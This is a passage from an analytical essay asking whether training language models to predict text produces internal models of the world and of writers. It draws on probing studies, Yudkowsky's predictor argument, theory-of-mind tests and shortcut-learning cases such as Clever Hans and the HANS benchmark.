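Training adjusts both networks to make this prediction easier, alongside the usual next-token training. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both kinds of prediction are perfect, h(t) must be a belief state. Anyone who has h(t) can calculate the probabilities for the next token. Given that token, they can calculate h(t + 1), then the probabilities for the token after that, and so on to the end of the sequence, without using the earlier tokens. So h(t) must contain all the information in the tokens so far that helps predict the later ones.

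On the random taxi routes, this method raised the score for treating the same place alike from 0.65 to 0.71. With 75% of turns replaced, 95% of routes stayed valid, compared with 85% for standard training. The implied map still contained a few false streets, mostly local. Training a network to predict several tokens ahead worked just as well on detours but didn't improve the score for treating the same place alike. The standard network also did better than in the original study, where it scored 0.50 and 74% on the two tests. Teoh and colleagues trained on the data six times instead of once, so part of the original failure may have come from too little training.

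The method also scored nearly 100% on finding a path through a star-shaped graph, the task Bachmann and Nagarajan had used to show that next-token training can fail. The gains on ordinary text were small. A model with 1.3 billion parameters averaged 59.2% on standard tests, compared with 58.8% for normal training. It was slightly worse at predicting the next token, with an average log loss of about 3.44 bits, compared with 3.40 for normal training. As with weather and orbits, the network trained to represent the process better was not the best predictor.

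### Places, dates and rhymes in language models

Researchers can test whether a language model represents known facts about the world, such as where a city is, even though nobody can write down the full hidden state behind a newspaper article. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Meta's Llama-2 models the names of almost 40,000 places and used linear probes to recover their latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. The probe reached an R² of 0.91 on the largest model. Probes on that model also recovered the years in which historical figures died (0.84) and the release dates of songs, films and books (0.89).

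The model might have recorded only which country each place is in, leaving the probe to convert countries into coordinates. To check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes leaving out one country at a time. The probes usually placed the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. They call this weak evidence that the model has something like coordinates of its own.

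*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) gives evidence that a language model also uses such information. In the smallest Llama-2 model, release dates lie along a curve that bends through several dimensions of the network's activity. When Modell moved the activity along this curve as the model completed a sentence about a song, film or book, its answer changed to a year close to the one Modell was aiming for. The experiment covers dates but not places, and it tests only direct questions about the date. A stronger test would be to move a film's date from 1955 to 2015 and check whether the model then predicts that its characters carry mobile phones.

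Language models also represent words they haven't written yet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The model normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that feature, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". Such planning helps with prediction because guessing the rhyme makes the words leading up to it easier to predict. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had further training after it learned to predict text, so the result doesn't show that prediction alone produced the planning.

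Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero represents the best future moves, and that in some positions its choice of move depends on these representations. Developers trained the network to play well, so this too is indirect evidence about what a model can learn by predicting records.

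### What a patchy model means for the argument

Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample to the idea that training on form alone yields only patterns in form. It formed an internal representation of the board, which was not in its training data, and used it to predict moves. Bender and Koller could correctly reply that the model cannot connect this board to a real one, but the argument about prediction doesn't depend on that connection.

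The evidence gives less support to Sutskever's version, in which better prediction brings a more faithful representation of the whole world. These networks tracked the state best where it affected the next token and where the training data had covered it well. Such a representation can still be a model, since Craik held that every working model breaks down somewhere. But finding one accurate part is weak evidence about the rest, so a probe that finds a taxi's location, for example, doesn't show that the network could find a way around a closed road.

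One test of a text model is whether two descriptions of the same situation lead it to the same expectations. Vafa and colleagues tried this with puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues settled the answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about what could come next, scoring 0.21 out of 1 for consistency. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may do better. A model with the same weakness on medical reports could predict the ammonia level correctly from one account of a patient and wrongly from an equivalent account in a different order.

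Human writing is more like championship games and efficient taxi routes than random wandering, because people write for a purpose and return to the same subjects. There is also far more of it, and it includes many mistakes and detours. A text predictor should therefore model the subjects people often write about well and other subjects poorly. Gurnee and Tegmark's results fit this expectation. The probe that scored 0.91 for places around the world scored only 0.36 for places within New York City, most of which are obscure.

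## Predicting human writing and modelling its writers

A text depends on its writer as well as its subject. Two people who know the same facts about New York will describe it differently, because they have different aims, assume different readers and make different mistakes. According to premise 5, a good enough text predictor has to model these writers as well as the world they describe. Some supporters of the argument go further and conclude that such a predictor could think at least as well as the writers.

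### Errors, drafts and an invented word

The best-known version of this claim is Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), where GPT is OpenAI's name for its language models. Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text is a different task from writing it, and often a harder one. He is responding to many people's assumption that a network trained on human writing can't become more capable than the people who wrote it.

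Yudkowsky's first example is human error. Suppose a schoolchild always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, and so writes 52 − 38 = 26. The child needs no insight to make this mistake, but to predict that the same child will write 71 − 46 = 35, a predictor has to work out the faulty rule from earlier answers, apply it, and keep it separate from the correct rule that other children use. He compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone so well that she can guess his mistakes and perform them, even if she isn't prone to them herself.

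People can also spend hours or days on a text and throw away drafts that nobody else sees. A network has to predict each token of the finished version in a single pass through its layers, which Yudkowsky loosely estimates at 200 steps for GPT-4. A rap battle may take someone an hour to write, but the network gets a lower loss if it can predict the lines without that time.

In Yudkowsky's most extreme example, someone told to make up random words says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo." The speaker can say anything. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps reads the speaker's entire social media history, and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. That mind could play the speaker convincingly, but it would be far more capable than the speaker. He doesn't claim that GPTs are anywhere near this level.

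Writers also record things they could not have predicted, such as the day's news or the results of an experiment. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares, in which doctors write up cases of a disease that nobody understands. The doctors note that a bat farmer arrived with a cough and later developed a fever. A predictor trained on many such reports could lower its loss by finding a pattern in the disease that no doctor had noticed.

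These examples show that training a network to lower its loss can reward abilities the writers didn't have, but the network may still fail to learn them.

### Is prediction harder than being a person?

Yudkowsky also calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs train on is harder than "being an actual human". Critics objected that being a human is not a well-defined task. Being a human may even be a prediction task. According to the theory of predictive coding, which Astral Codex Ten describes, the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong. Predicting that input perfectly would be as open-ended as predicting text perfectly, since a physicist reading a detector's screen would have to foresee the outcome of each particle collision.

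A fair comparison therefore has to specify how well each task is done. One critic pointed out that predicting visual input well enough to live as a typical human is clearly easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly. But it may well be harder than predicting the internet as well as GPT-4 did.

Another critic imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which the opponent announces each move in advance, but encrypted. Winning every round would require breaking the encryption. A network that wins a third of the rounds has not broken it, so the difficulty of perfect play is little evidence of the network's abilities.

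Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he was describing the direction in which training pushes a network. Even after a network reaches roughly human ability, training changes its parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss, and for many passages that means drawing better inferences than any person could. Yudkowsky accepted a reading along these lines.

This is a good reply to the claim that human ability is a ceiling. But training advances by small steps, so it also matters whether small improvements lower the loss. Getting slightly better at predicting experimental results lowers the loss slightly, which training can build on, but a slightly better idea of how to reverse a hash usually doesn't lower the loss.

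A predictor that gave equal probabilities to 10,000 plausible nonsense words would have a loss of 13.3 bits on the word "mongo", compared with 2.3 bits for Yudkowsky's imagined mind. It would hardly be worth modelling one stranger's brain in detail to reduce the loss by 11 bits once, when the same capacity could improve predictions of millions of ordinary sentences. A network of limited size will therefore tend to model writers in ways that improve many predictions.

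One commenter also accused Yudkowsky of a "motte-and-bailey", meaning advancing a bold claim and defending only a safer one. Yudkowsky's examples show that the training task is prediction, but his title makes a claim about what the trained networks are, which the task alone doesn't determine.

### The physics professor

Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website of their book, If Anyone Builds It, imagine a transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question. The professor thinks in silence, then gives an answer that nobody has given before. They argue that a system has to predict how the professor will understand the question, what physics the professor knows and how they will apply it in order to predict the answer accurately. A system that can do this must be able to reason about new problems in physics at least as well as the professor.

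The inference from predicting the answer to being able to produce it is strong, because a language model writes by drawing tokens from its own predictions. If it gives the correct explanation a probability of 90%, it will write that explanation about nine times in ten when asked for the answer. The answer is new, so the model can't have copied it. Someone might still deny that the model understands physics, as Block would have, but it can do the part of the professor's work that matters to the student.

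It is less certain that training for a low loss would produce such a system. Most words in the professor's answer are easy to predict without reasoning about physics, especially because the network sees the professor's real words up to each point. The hard reasoning may affect only one or two words, such as the name of the force that matters, and once the network has seen those, the rest of the sentence may be predictable from any textbook.

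*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* uses a star-shaped graph to show how this can go wrong. The network receives the graph as a list of connections and has to write out the path from the centre to a named endpoint. Because training supplies the correct path so far, the network can find almost every next point by looking up what the last one connects to. Only the first step requires planning. Networks of two different designs learned the lookup but not the planning, so they failed when they had to write a whole path themselves. This is a clear case of a network learning to continue a line of thought but not to begin one, although physics transcripts reward partial knowledge more than this task does.

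Predicting the professor is also a better example of modelling physics than of modelling a mind. Experts usually give correct answers, so a system could predict the professor's answer by solving the problem and adding a few facts about how professors talk. It would need a closer model of the professor to predict a mistake. To predict a writer who believes that the Earth is flat, the system has to model the writer's beliefs and can mostly ignore the Earth's real shape.

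### Theory and simulation

Philosophers and psychologists have long argued about how people predict one another. According to *theory theory*, people know general rules about minds, such as "people look for their keys where they last saw them", and use these rules to predict what others will do. According to *simulation theory*, which Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed from the 1980s, people imagine being in the other person's position, use their own minds to work out what they would do, and expect the other person to do the same.

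Simulation theorists often cite a study in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about two travellers who reach an airport 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One flight left on time, while the other was delayed and left five minutes ago. Almost everyone said that the second traveller would be more upset. Few people have learned a rule about this, so they probably imagined how they would feel. However, people also make mistakes that are hard to explain if they are only imagining themselves in the situation. For instance, they underestimate how much more money they will ask for a mug once they own it. Simulation theorists can reply that these people imagined the situation badly. Many researchers now think that people use both simulation and learned rules.

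Whether a system that models a thought can also do the thinking depends on which of the two accounts describes it. A system that predicts a thinker by simulation already does the thinking, but one that uses a theory may not, just as a doctor can predict the course of a fever without having one. This difference almost disappears when the system predicts the professor's answer to a new problem, because no general rule about physicists will reveal that answer and the system has to solve the problem somehow.

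A language model starts training without anything like a human mind, so it can simulate people only if training builds something that works like human thought. The pseudonymous AI researcher janus argued in the 2022 essay *Simulators* that a well-trained language model is best understood as a simulator. On this view, the network resembles the laws of physics. It continues a scene according to rules it has learned, and the characters can have goals even though the rules have none. This would explain why the same network can write as a saint or as a murderer.

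Yudkowsky rejects the label. He doubts that a network's main achievement is being able to become any person, and that choosing which person is then easy. Working out exactly who is speaking seems to him harder than speaking as they do. He also points out that people can predict how a flint will break without behaving like a flint.

Text alone can't easily settle this dispute, because a perfect simulator would write the same things as any other perfect predictor. A partial test is to ask a network to predict a news event directly, then to have it write out a person's step-by-step reasoning about the event before predicting again. If the second forecast is better, the network may be gaining ability by repeating steps it learned from people, or it may be benefiting from the extra computation that writing out the steps provides. The answer may also vary between cases. The easiest way to predict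 the child's subtraction is to run the child's faulty rule, which is a small simulation, but no simulation will help to predict a slip of the finger.

### What networks infer about a writer

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models sometimes form rough and partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write. In his account, a person's beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something, and that intention leads to words. The model is trained only on the words. But if a text begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", the model can predict the rest better if it infers what else such a writer would believe.

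Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, another third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both, even where the two conflicted. Each article consisted of ten statements by a single author, whose type was not labelled. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 articles. A linear probe of the network's activity five tokens into an article identified the author's type 98% of the time.

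If each token was one statement, and the two sets were the same size and didn't overlap, no method could have done better. An author who believed everything would by chance draw all five statements from one set 1 time in 16, and would then look like an A or B author. Since a third of the authors believed everything, the lowest possible error rate would be 1 in 48, or about 2%.

Andreas also started the network from its average activity on articles by A authors. It then generated text like an A author's 89% of the time, so the information affected the text. However, the network only had to learn which statements occur together. The experiment shows that it can infer which of three types an author belongs to, which is much less than modelling an author's thoughts.

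Ordinary text provides some evidence too. The neuron in Radford's network that tracked whether an Amazon review was favourable matched the reviewer's star rating 92% of the time, although the network was never given the ratings. In a study of text adventures and laboratory instructions by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Andreas, linear probes recovered the states of objects with up to 97% accuracy, including states the text only implied. When the researchers edited a network's activity to represent a beaker as empty, it never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out. Andreas interprets this activity as representing someone's beliefs, but it could equally represent the beaker itself, since the people in these texts are usually right about what is in front of them.

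In other experiments, researchers asked language models questions whose most common online answer is false. With an ordinary introduction, the models answered about 38% truthfully. They answered 58% truthfully when the introduction described the speaker as a careful Professor Smith, and fewer than 20% when it contained conspiracy theories. The introductions didn't contain the answers, so the models had learned some true answers that they gave only when the text suggested a truthful speaker. With the ordinary introduction, larger models were wrong more often than smaller ones, as one would expect if they were better at predicting what people say, including myths.

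*I Predict Therefore I Am* offers a theoretical reason for networks to represent writers. It assumes that hidden concepts generate the text, and that each concept has a limited number of possible values. Under fairly mild conditions, next-token training then produces internal representations that approximate the log probabilities of those concepts, given the text so far. A writer's type could be one such concept. Real writers may not fit this assumption, because a person's state of mind is not obviously a list of separate values.

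Language models can also infer much about real people. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich collected comments by 520 Reddit users and asked language models to guess personal details such as the writer's age, sex, income and location. GPT-4's first guess was correct about 85% of the time. In one example, the clue to the writer's location is a complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers make in Melbourne. The researchers scored the guesses against labels that people had inferred from the comments, so the study measured how well models infer what a careful human reader can. It also covered lasting facts about the writers, which are easier to infer than their thoughts as they wrote.

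### Stories about false beliefs

A story in which somebody is wrong can separate a person's beliefs from the facts, which the beaker experiment couldn't do. In a standard test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Most three-year-olds say that Sally will look in the box, where the marble is, but older children usually say the basket.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski wrote 40 sets of stories like this for language models. Each set had a story about a false belief, three versions in which the character knew the truth, and a reversed copy of each of these four. To pass a set, a model had to answer correctly on all eight stories. In results published in 2024, GPT-3.5 passed 20% of the sets and GPT-4 passed 75%, about as many as six-year-olds.

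Kosinski had released an earlier version of the study in 2023, and the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to its stories could make GPT-3.5 answer incorrectly. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed it contained chocolate. It made a similar mistake when he wrote that Sam couldn't read. The model seems to have matched the text to a familiar kind of story without tracking what Sam could see or know. Kosinski's later versions of the stories, in which the character knows the truth, guard against some of these errors.

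These failures are a poor guide to language models in 2026, which are far more capable. But a new model's success on the same stories would prove little, because the stories and Ullman's changes have been online for years. A fair test needs unpublished changes. Even then, a model could pass by applying a rule that people believe what they have seen or been told. That rule would be a modest theory of mind in the literal sense, but applying it would not show that the model simulates anyone's thinking.

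The tests are also about characters, whereas the argument is mainly about writers. The writer of Sally's story knows where the marble is, and a good predictor has to keep the writer's knowledge separate from Sally's.

### Centaur

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues described Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's decisions directly. They made it by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 on written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In one typical task, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines and learns from the results which pays better.

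Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' models did in almost every experiment. It also remained accurate when the researchers changed the story around a task, for instance by replacing spaceships with magic carpets. The psychologists' models are far simpler, often with only a few adjustable numbers, such as one for how quickly a person learns from a win. Researchers can learn something about the participant from these numbers even when the forecast is worse. Centaur has 70 billion parameters, and an accurate forecast from it doesn't reveal why the person made the choice.

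Wei Liu and Nai Ding, of Zhejiang University, tested whether Centaur depended on understanding the tasks. In four tasks, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to always press the same key. Centaur predicted best with the original instructions, but it often still beat the psychologists' models when these were removed or replaced. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relied partly on statistical patterns in the answers. People tend to repeat choices or switch between them in regular ways, and a system can learn these habits without knowing what the choices are for.

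The false instruction to "always press J" is a less decisive test than it seems, because Centaur sees each participant's earlier choices, and these participants had never received that instruction. An ideal predictor that read it and then saw someone press other keys would soon conclude that the person was ignoring it. The success without any instructions is stronger evidence that modelling people's habits is enough to produce at least part of the accuracy that seemed to come from modelling human thought.

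### What the text leaves out

A writer's words may not reveal enough for anyone to predict the next ones well. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, states the condition under which text is enough:

P(next word | text, unseen circumstances) = P(next word | text)

The text so far must be a sufficient statistic, meaning that once a predictor has read it, learning the writer's unseen intentions, knowledge or surroundings would not change the probabilities for the next word. When this condition fails, even the best predictor that sees only the text has to average over all the circumstances that fit it.

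Corielli illustrates the problem with a source of 0s and 1s that has two hidden regimes. In one, each digit is the opposite of the last. In the other, each digit is a fair coin toss. Suppose the source is tossing coins but happens to have produced 010101, and an ideal predictor is 90% sure it is in the alternating regime. The predictor then gives a 95% probability that the next digit is 0. Its probabilities imply an uncertainty of only 0.29 bits, but the real uncertainty of a coin toss is 1 bit. Its average loss on that toss is about 2.2 bits.

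Corielli calls the difference between 1 bit and 0.29 bits a *sufficiency gap* and describes the predictor's confidence as false authority. This description is slightly harsh, because across the runs that leave the predictor 90% sure of the regime, it is right about the regime 90% of the time and about the next digit 95% of the time. It looks overconfident only to someone who can see the regime, and a human reader with the same evidence would do no better.

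Raising the predictor's *temperature*, a setting that makes its outputs more random, doesn't help. In this example, raising it from 1 to 2 would increase the probability of a wrong digit in the alternating regime from 5% to about 19%, without giving the predictor any information about which regime it was in.

Outside evidence helps if it is reliable enough. Suppose a tool identifies the regime correctly 80% of the time and reports that the source is tossing coins. The predictor's belief in the alternating regime falls from 90% to 69%, so it still favours the wrong one. A tool that is right 95% of the time would reduce the belief to 32%. In general, a report changes which regime the predictor favours only if the tool's reliability exceeds the predictor's initial confidence. The predictor must also have learned what the tool's reports mean.

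Premise 5 therefore has the same limit as premise 1. A predictor can't model what has left no trace in the text. If someone writes "I'm fine" in a letter, and nothing else in it suggests otherwise, the best predictor has to allow that the writer may be well or may be hiding an illness. If nothing the speaker has ever written bears on the choice of "mongo", even Yudkowsky's imagined mind could not predict that choice from the text.

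### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, rejects an earlier step in the argument. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), that mimicking what people say "is not really to build a model of the world at all". In his view, language models mimic people, who do have a model of the world, so these systems can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

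Sutton's reason is that the next token is something for the model to say, not the world's response to what it said. If a user replies to a chatbot in an unexpected way, the chatbot doesn't learn from the surprise as an animal would. It also can't discover during the conversation that it said the wrong thing, because nothing defines the right thing to say. A system that learns by acting can compare each prediction with what happens next. Patel objected that next-token training does the same, since the network predicts a token and then adjusts when it sees the real one.

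Patel's reply is right about training. Much of what people write reports what happened, so predicting what they write often requires predicting the event. Othello-GPT's representation of the board also shows that mimicry can produce a world model.

Sutton is more convincing about what such training leaves out. A network trained only on text gets no evidence of what its own actions cause, only other people's accounts of what theirs cause. It may have extensive knowledge of the world and still be slow to detect that this knowledge doesn't fit its situation.

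Patel also asked about the language models that had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas the physical world has to be learned from experience. He added that the models had in some way been given the goal of finding a proof.

The same reply applies to the AI proofs of 2026, which might seem to confirm the physics professor's answer. AGI Friday mentions one on the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The AI used an idea from another area of mathematics. Results like this show that systems built on text prediction can go beyond the people whose writing they learned from. But, as with today's chatbots, developers also trained these systems with reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct proof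 whether or not any mathematician would have written it. A better test of prediction would be to give a network trained only to predict text some problems that people solved after its training text ended.

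## Shortcuts that predict well for the wrong reasons

New problems are a better test than familiar ones because a system can often answer familiar questions correctly without the reasoning they seem to require. If a network can reach a low loss without that reasoning, premise 4 is in doubt, because training would produce a good predictor that doesn't track the part of the process people care about. Psychologists found a similar problem long before neural networks existed in Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' unintentional cues.

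### Clever Hans

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, spent years teaching arithmetic to his horse, Hans. By 1904 Hans was answering questions in front of crowds by tapping a hoof the right number of times. A commission of experts looked for tricks and found none. Hans even answered correctly when von Osten was away and other people asked the questions.

In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst published the tests that explained Hans's answers. In some trials the questioner knew the answer, and in others nobody present did, for example because the questioner held up a card without looking at the number on it. Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the number, but less than one time in ten when nobody did. He also failed when blinkers stopped him from seeing the questioner.

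Pfungst then worked out what Hans was watching. After asking a question, people leaned forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began tapping. When the taps reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads rose a little, and Hans stopped. The questioners didn't realise they were making these movements. Pfungst could make Hans start and stop by making them on purpose, without asking anything.

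The horse Clever Hans could answer correctly without doing arithmetic because someone in front of him had already done it. In ordinary performances, the questioner expected the correct answer, so observers could not tell from Hans's successes, however many, whether he was following the arithmetic or the questioner's expectation.

### What counts as a shortcut

Hans relied on a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) stress that shortcuts do well on standard tests, not just on the training data. They also describe laboratory rats that seemed to distinguish subtle shades of colour in a maze, despite their poor colour vision, but were in fact smelling the paint.

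Developers usually train a network on a random part of one body of data and test it on the rest. This standard test catches a network that has only memorised its training examples, but it misses shortcuts, because the coincidence a shortcut relies on also appears in the test examples. Researchers can expose the shortcut only by testing the network on data in which the coincidence no longer holds.

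As a small example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons were in the other two. The pictures could be sorted in at least three ways, by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned to sort them by position. When the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing.

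The training pictures don't show that shape is the right rule. People prefer it because of what they already know about stars and moons. The network relied on position because of its inductive bias. The researchers note that a convolutional network, which detects the same patterns everywhere in a picture, could not have used this shortcut.

### A detector that recognised the hospital

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues described a shortcut with more serious consequences. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center in Maryland. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. It scored 0.931 on new scans from the same two hospitals but only 0.815 on scans from a group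 of hospitals in Indiana.

The two training hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia, which appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH. A network could also identify the hospital from a scan more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place beside patients. Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, using no other information, would have given an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled data.

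Geirhos and colleagues say that the detector predicted reasonably well without learning much about pneumonia. This is a little harsh, because the detector still scored 0.815 in Indiana, well above guessing, and the difference between Mount Sinai and the NIH could hardly help there. It had probably learned something about both lungs and hospitals, but how much of each can't be worked out from its score at the original hospitals.

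### Sentences that share their words

Another well-known case comes from *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). Their strongest model was BERT, a language model that Google had trained to fill in missing words. After further training on a standard set of sentence pairs, it was 84% accurate on new pairs from the same source.

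McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models were using a simple rule: if the first sentence contains all the words of the second, the second follows. The rule often works, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". They wrote a new test full of such pairs and named it HANS, after the horse Clever Hans. BERT was nearly always right when the second sentence followed from the first. On pairs like the one about the doctor, where it did not follow, BERT was right only 16% of the time, while random guessing would have scored 50%.

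McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 pairs in the training data for which the rule gave the right answer and 261 for which it gave the wrong one. A model can therefore learn a shortcut even when hundreds of training examples contradict it.

In a later study, McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on the same pairs, changing only the random choices made in training. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on the standard test, but from 0% to 66% on one simple kind of pair, in which the subject and object change places. Copies with nearly the same score on the standard test had therefore learned quite different rules.

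### A cue that is right 95% of the time

Networks tend to learn a shortcut when the cue is simpler than the cause, the two usually coincide in training, and relying on either gives nearly the same loss. Suppose a network has to predict whether a hospital report ends in "pneumonia" or "clear", which are equally common. The ward number at the top of the report predicts the right word 95% of the time, because doctors send most suspected cases to one ward. The condition of the lungs predicts it 97% of the time, but the network has to work that out from findings scattered through the report.

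The best predictor that uses only the ward number gives a probability of 95% to the word it points to. Its average loss is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.286 bits

The same calculation for the lungs gives 0.194 bits. The difference is only 0.092 bits per report, which would hardly show in the average loss per token.

Compression offers one way to weigh this small gain against the greater complexity of the better rule. Suppose the ward rule takes 10 bits to describe and the lung rule takes 1,000. The total length of a file that contains the rule and the final words of N reports is then

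ward: 10 + 0.286N

lungs: 1,000 + 0.194N

The ward rule gives the shorter file until there are about 10,800 reports. Training a neural network doesn't involve counting bits this way, but Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual training method also favours simple functions.

They add that log loss tends to stop a network from learning more once it has found a simple predictor. In this example, training pushes the network harder the further its predictions are from what happened. At first, every prediction is 50 percentage points out. Once the network relies on the ward number, 95% of its predictions are 5 points out, and the average error is 9.5 points. If the two clues' errors are independent, the push towards using the lungs falls to about a fifth of its original strength. The network can still learn about the lungs, but more slowly.

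Now suppose the hospital reorganises its wards, so that the ward number points to the wrong word 95% of the time. The predictors have finished training and don't adjust:

| Predictor uses | Loss before (bits) | Right before | Loss after (bits) | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Ward number | 0.29 | 95% | 4.11 | 5% |
| Lungs | 0.19 | 97% | 0.19 | 97% |
| Both | 0.09 | 97% | 0.88 | 97% |

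After the change, the predictor that relied on the ward number would predict better if it ignored the report. The one that uses both clues still favours the right word 97% of the time, because it gives the lungs more weight when the clues disagree, but it has lost most of its confidence.

The bottom row poses a problem for the argument about prediction. Under premise 2, the best predictor uses every trace that bears on what comes next, including the ward number. An ideal predictor of the original reports therefore uses both the shortcut and the cause. Its loss rises nearly tenfold when the wards change, and a lower loss in training does not prevent this.

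### Breaking the coincidence

The obvious remedy is to train on data in which the cue and the cause don't always occur together. When McCoy and colleagues added sentence pairs that broke the overlap rule to the training data, BERT did far better on new pairs of the same kinds. Lifu Tu and colleagues found in 2020 that pretrained language models can learn from a small number of such counterexamples, but did as badly as models with no pretraining when counterexamples were scarce.

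This is a strong reply in defence of language models, because their training text is far more varied than X-rays from two hospitals. A rule about one hospital's ward numbers helps little with reports from thousands of other hospitals, while the signs of pneumonia are much the same everywhere.

Variety doesn't always help, however. Within either of Zech's hospitals, knowing which hospital a scan came from didn't help predict who had pneumonia. The hospital became a useful cue only when the researchers pooled the two sets of scans. Geirhos and colleagues say that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts, and that enlarging a dataset by some orders of magnitude does not remove them.

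A capable predictor can also keep a shortcut by making it conditional. If scans from ward 7 usually show pneumonia at one hospital and are usually clear at another, the ward number alone is useless when the data are pooled. But a network that recognises the hospital's name or the style of its reports can learn a separate ward rule for each hospital, and then predict as well as before. More varied data require the network to store more rules. At some point, learning about lungs takes less capacity than storing the rules, though nobody can say in advance when that happens.

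### What falling loss rewards

A pneumonia detector predicts only one label per scan, so training puts little pressure on it to improve once it finds a good cue, whereas a language model has to predict every token. Supporters of the argument can reply that a language model soon learns the simple cues and can then reduce its loss further only by learning deeper structure. The ward example partly supports this reply. Once a predictor uses the ward number, adding the lungs saves another 0.197 bits per report, more than twice the gap between the two clues taken separately.

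The word "only" is too strong, though. A network can also lower its remaining loss by memorising rare facts or learning more elaborate cues.

Pachocki's post for OpenAI is the best recent evidence for the reply. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began to appear when it moved to a model with an average loss of about 0.76 on OpenAI's own code. A shortcut is unlikely to explain these results, because no text contained the solutions and a proof has to be correct at every step. Pachocki adds that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

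*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The models became much better at prediction, but we can't tell from the loss curve what they learned. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed set of code that it keeps out of training. Memorising the training data wouldn't lower that loss, but a shortcut that works throughout the company's code would. The mathematical results are therefore better evidence than the falling loss that the models learned deeper structure.

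Loss is also less closely tied to ability than the mathematical results might suggest. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, but still finds loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

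According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader measures of AI capability do not show the sudden change of pace seen in the loss figures. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as written reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the loss curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI has said that the held-out set is small.

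Geirhos and colleagues argue that we should never credit a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. They adapted this rule from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who in 1903 advised against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one would do. The rule is sound for a test that offers an easy cue, as the sentence pairs did. It applies less strongly where researchers have looked for such a cue and not found one, or where they have changed the network's internal state and its predictions have changed to match, as with Othello-GPT's board.

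### Shortcuts in recent language models

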